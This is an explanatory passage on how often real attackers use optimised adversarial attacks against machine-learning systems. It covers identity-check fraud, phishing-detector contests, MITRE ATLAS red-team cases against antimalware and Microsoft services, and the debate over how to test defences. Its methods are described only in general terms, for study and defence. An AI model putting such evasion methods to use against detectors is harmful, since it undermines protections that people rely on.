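Two more cases involve face recognition. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including some with masks and others with deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Deepfakes use machine learning to imitate a person, not to search for a classifier's mistakes.

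The design of the target systems may explain part of this preference for simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and the final decision is not immediate. An attacker using SPSA or HopSkipJump needs prompt answers that can be matched to particular queries. MIM does not require any answers, but the adversarial example it produces still has to pass every layer.

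Attacks also take human effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a black-box detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A ranking by queries doesn't measure how long the winners spent thinking, and research papers usually leave this out too. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour.

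More recent work has not produced a counterexample. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. It cites earlier work led by Apruzzese and does not report a new search. These detectors are difficult targets for attacks designed for images, because their inputs depend on one another and an arbitrary change may not correspond to any possible network traffic.

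### Optimisation in red-team exercises

Security teams have used optimised attacks on real products, with permission or for research. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that was still being updated in 2026, includes several such exercises. The security company Trend Micro reported that ATLAS had accepted only 31 case studies by May 2025. Not all of them concern evasion; Trend Micro's own is about a poisoned development pipeline. NIST counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

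In one ATLAS case, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, researchers used gradients to alter malware files until a surrogate model accepted them. Most of the altered files also got past the target antimalware model. This is a transfer attack like MIM, but on files instead of images.

PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* describes an exercise in which Microsoft's security team obtained the target model and its data, optimised adversarial examples offline with full access, and replayed them through the service's public interface. Although the replay resembles a black-box attack, the team generated the examples using a white-box attack.

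A second Microsoft exercise, recorded in the *Case Studies Page* of an earlier version of the catalogue, comes closest to SPSA and HopSkipJump. The team queried a public version of a model and built a system that kept making changes too small for a person to notice to a picture until the model got it wrong. The record includes neither the name of an algorithm nor whether the system used scores or labels.

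| Case | Who carried it out | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Criminals | None found |
| Identity checks at ID.me | Fraudsters | None reported |
| Antimalware model | Researchers | Gradients of a surrogate, then transfer |
| Azure service | Microsoft's red team | White-box, then replay |
| Edge AI product | Microsoft's red team | Automated search guided by queries |

NIST lists further demonstrations by researchers, including one in which they trained a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned to evade the original. It says these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild. The demonstrations show that optimised attacks can work on commercial products, but they are not evidence that criminals use them.

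### Undetected and future attacks

A successful evasion triggers no alert from the model, so the victim may never learn that anybody altered the input. Even a victim who notices may not recognise that the input was optimised, or may keep the incident private. Nobody knows what share of optimised attacks is noticed, identified and published, but if it were one in 1,000, a record with no cases would still be statistically compatible with about 3,000 attacks.

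Query attacks leave thousands of near-duplicate queries in a service's logs, while a transfer attack such as MIM may leave one ordinary-looking upload. A lack of reports is therefore somewhat better evidence against widespread use of query attacks than against widespread use of transfer attacks.

One way to reduce this bias is to start from attacks that succeeded. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues collected messages that had passed every filter at five companies over ten months and that recipients then reported. To study them, the researchers had to build a tool to overcome cloaking, which hides a phishing page from automated scanners. An attacker who can hide the page from the detector has little need to optimise its pixels. The sample still leaves out every message that completely deceived its recipient.

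An attacker can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best candidate. This is an assumption about what attackers might do, not an observation. Still, the title of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues could be true even if attackers ran a search like Square Attack.

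Attackers may also change their methods. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a real attacker picks the working method that takes the fewest resources. If so, cropping and blurring are popular because of today's defences and the resources each method now requires. Better detection of such edits, or easier tools for optimised attacks, could lead attackers to switch. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which circumvented seven of the nine defences it examined from a single conference, argues that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

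Researchers disagree about what to test. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Carlini and colleagues regard a defence that works only against attackers unaware of it as a bare minimum. Part of the disagreement comes from the purpose of the test. Carlini and colleagues say that testing a spam filter whose attackers cannot reach the model needs a very different evaluation from testing the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision.

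The second kind of test is useful whether or not real attackers exist. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack searches for failures directly, so it can reveal a weakness that ordinary use might eventually trigger by accident.
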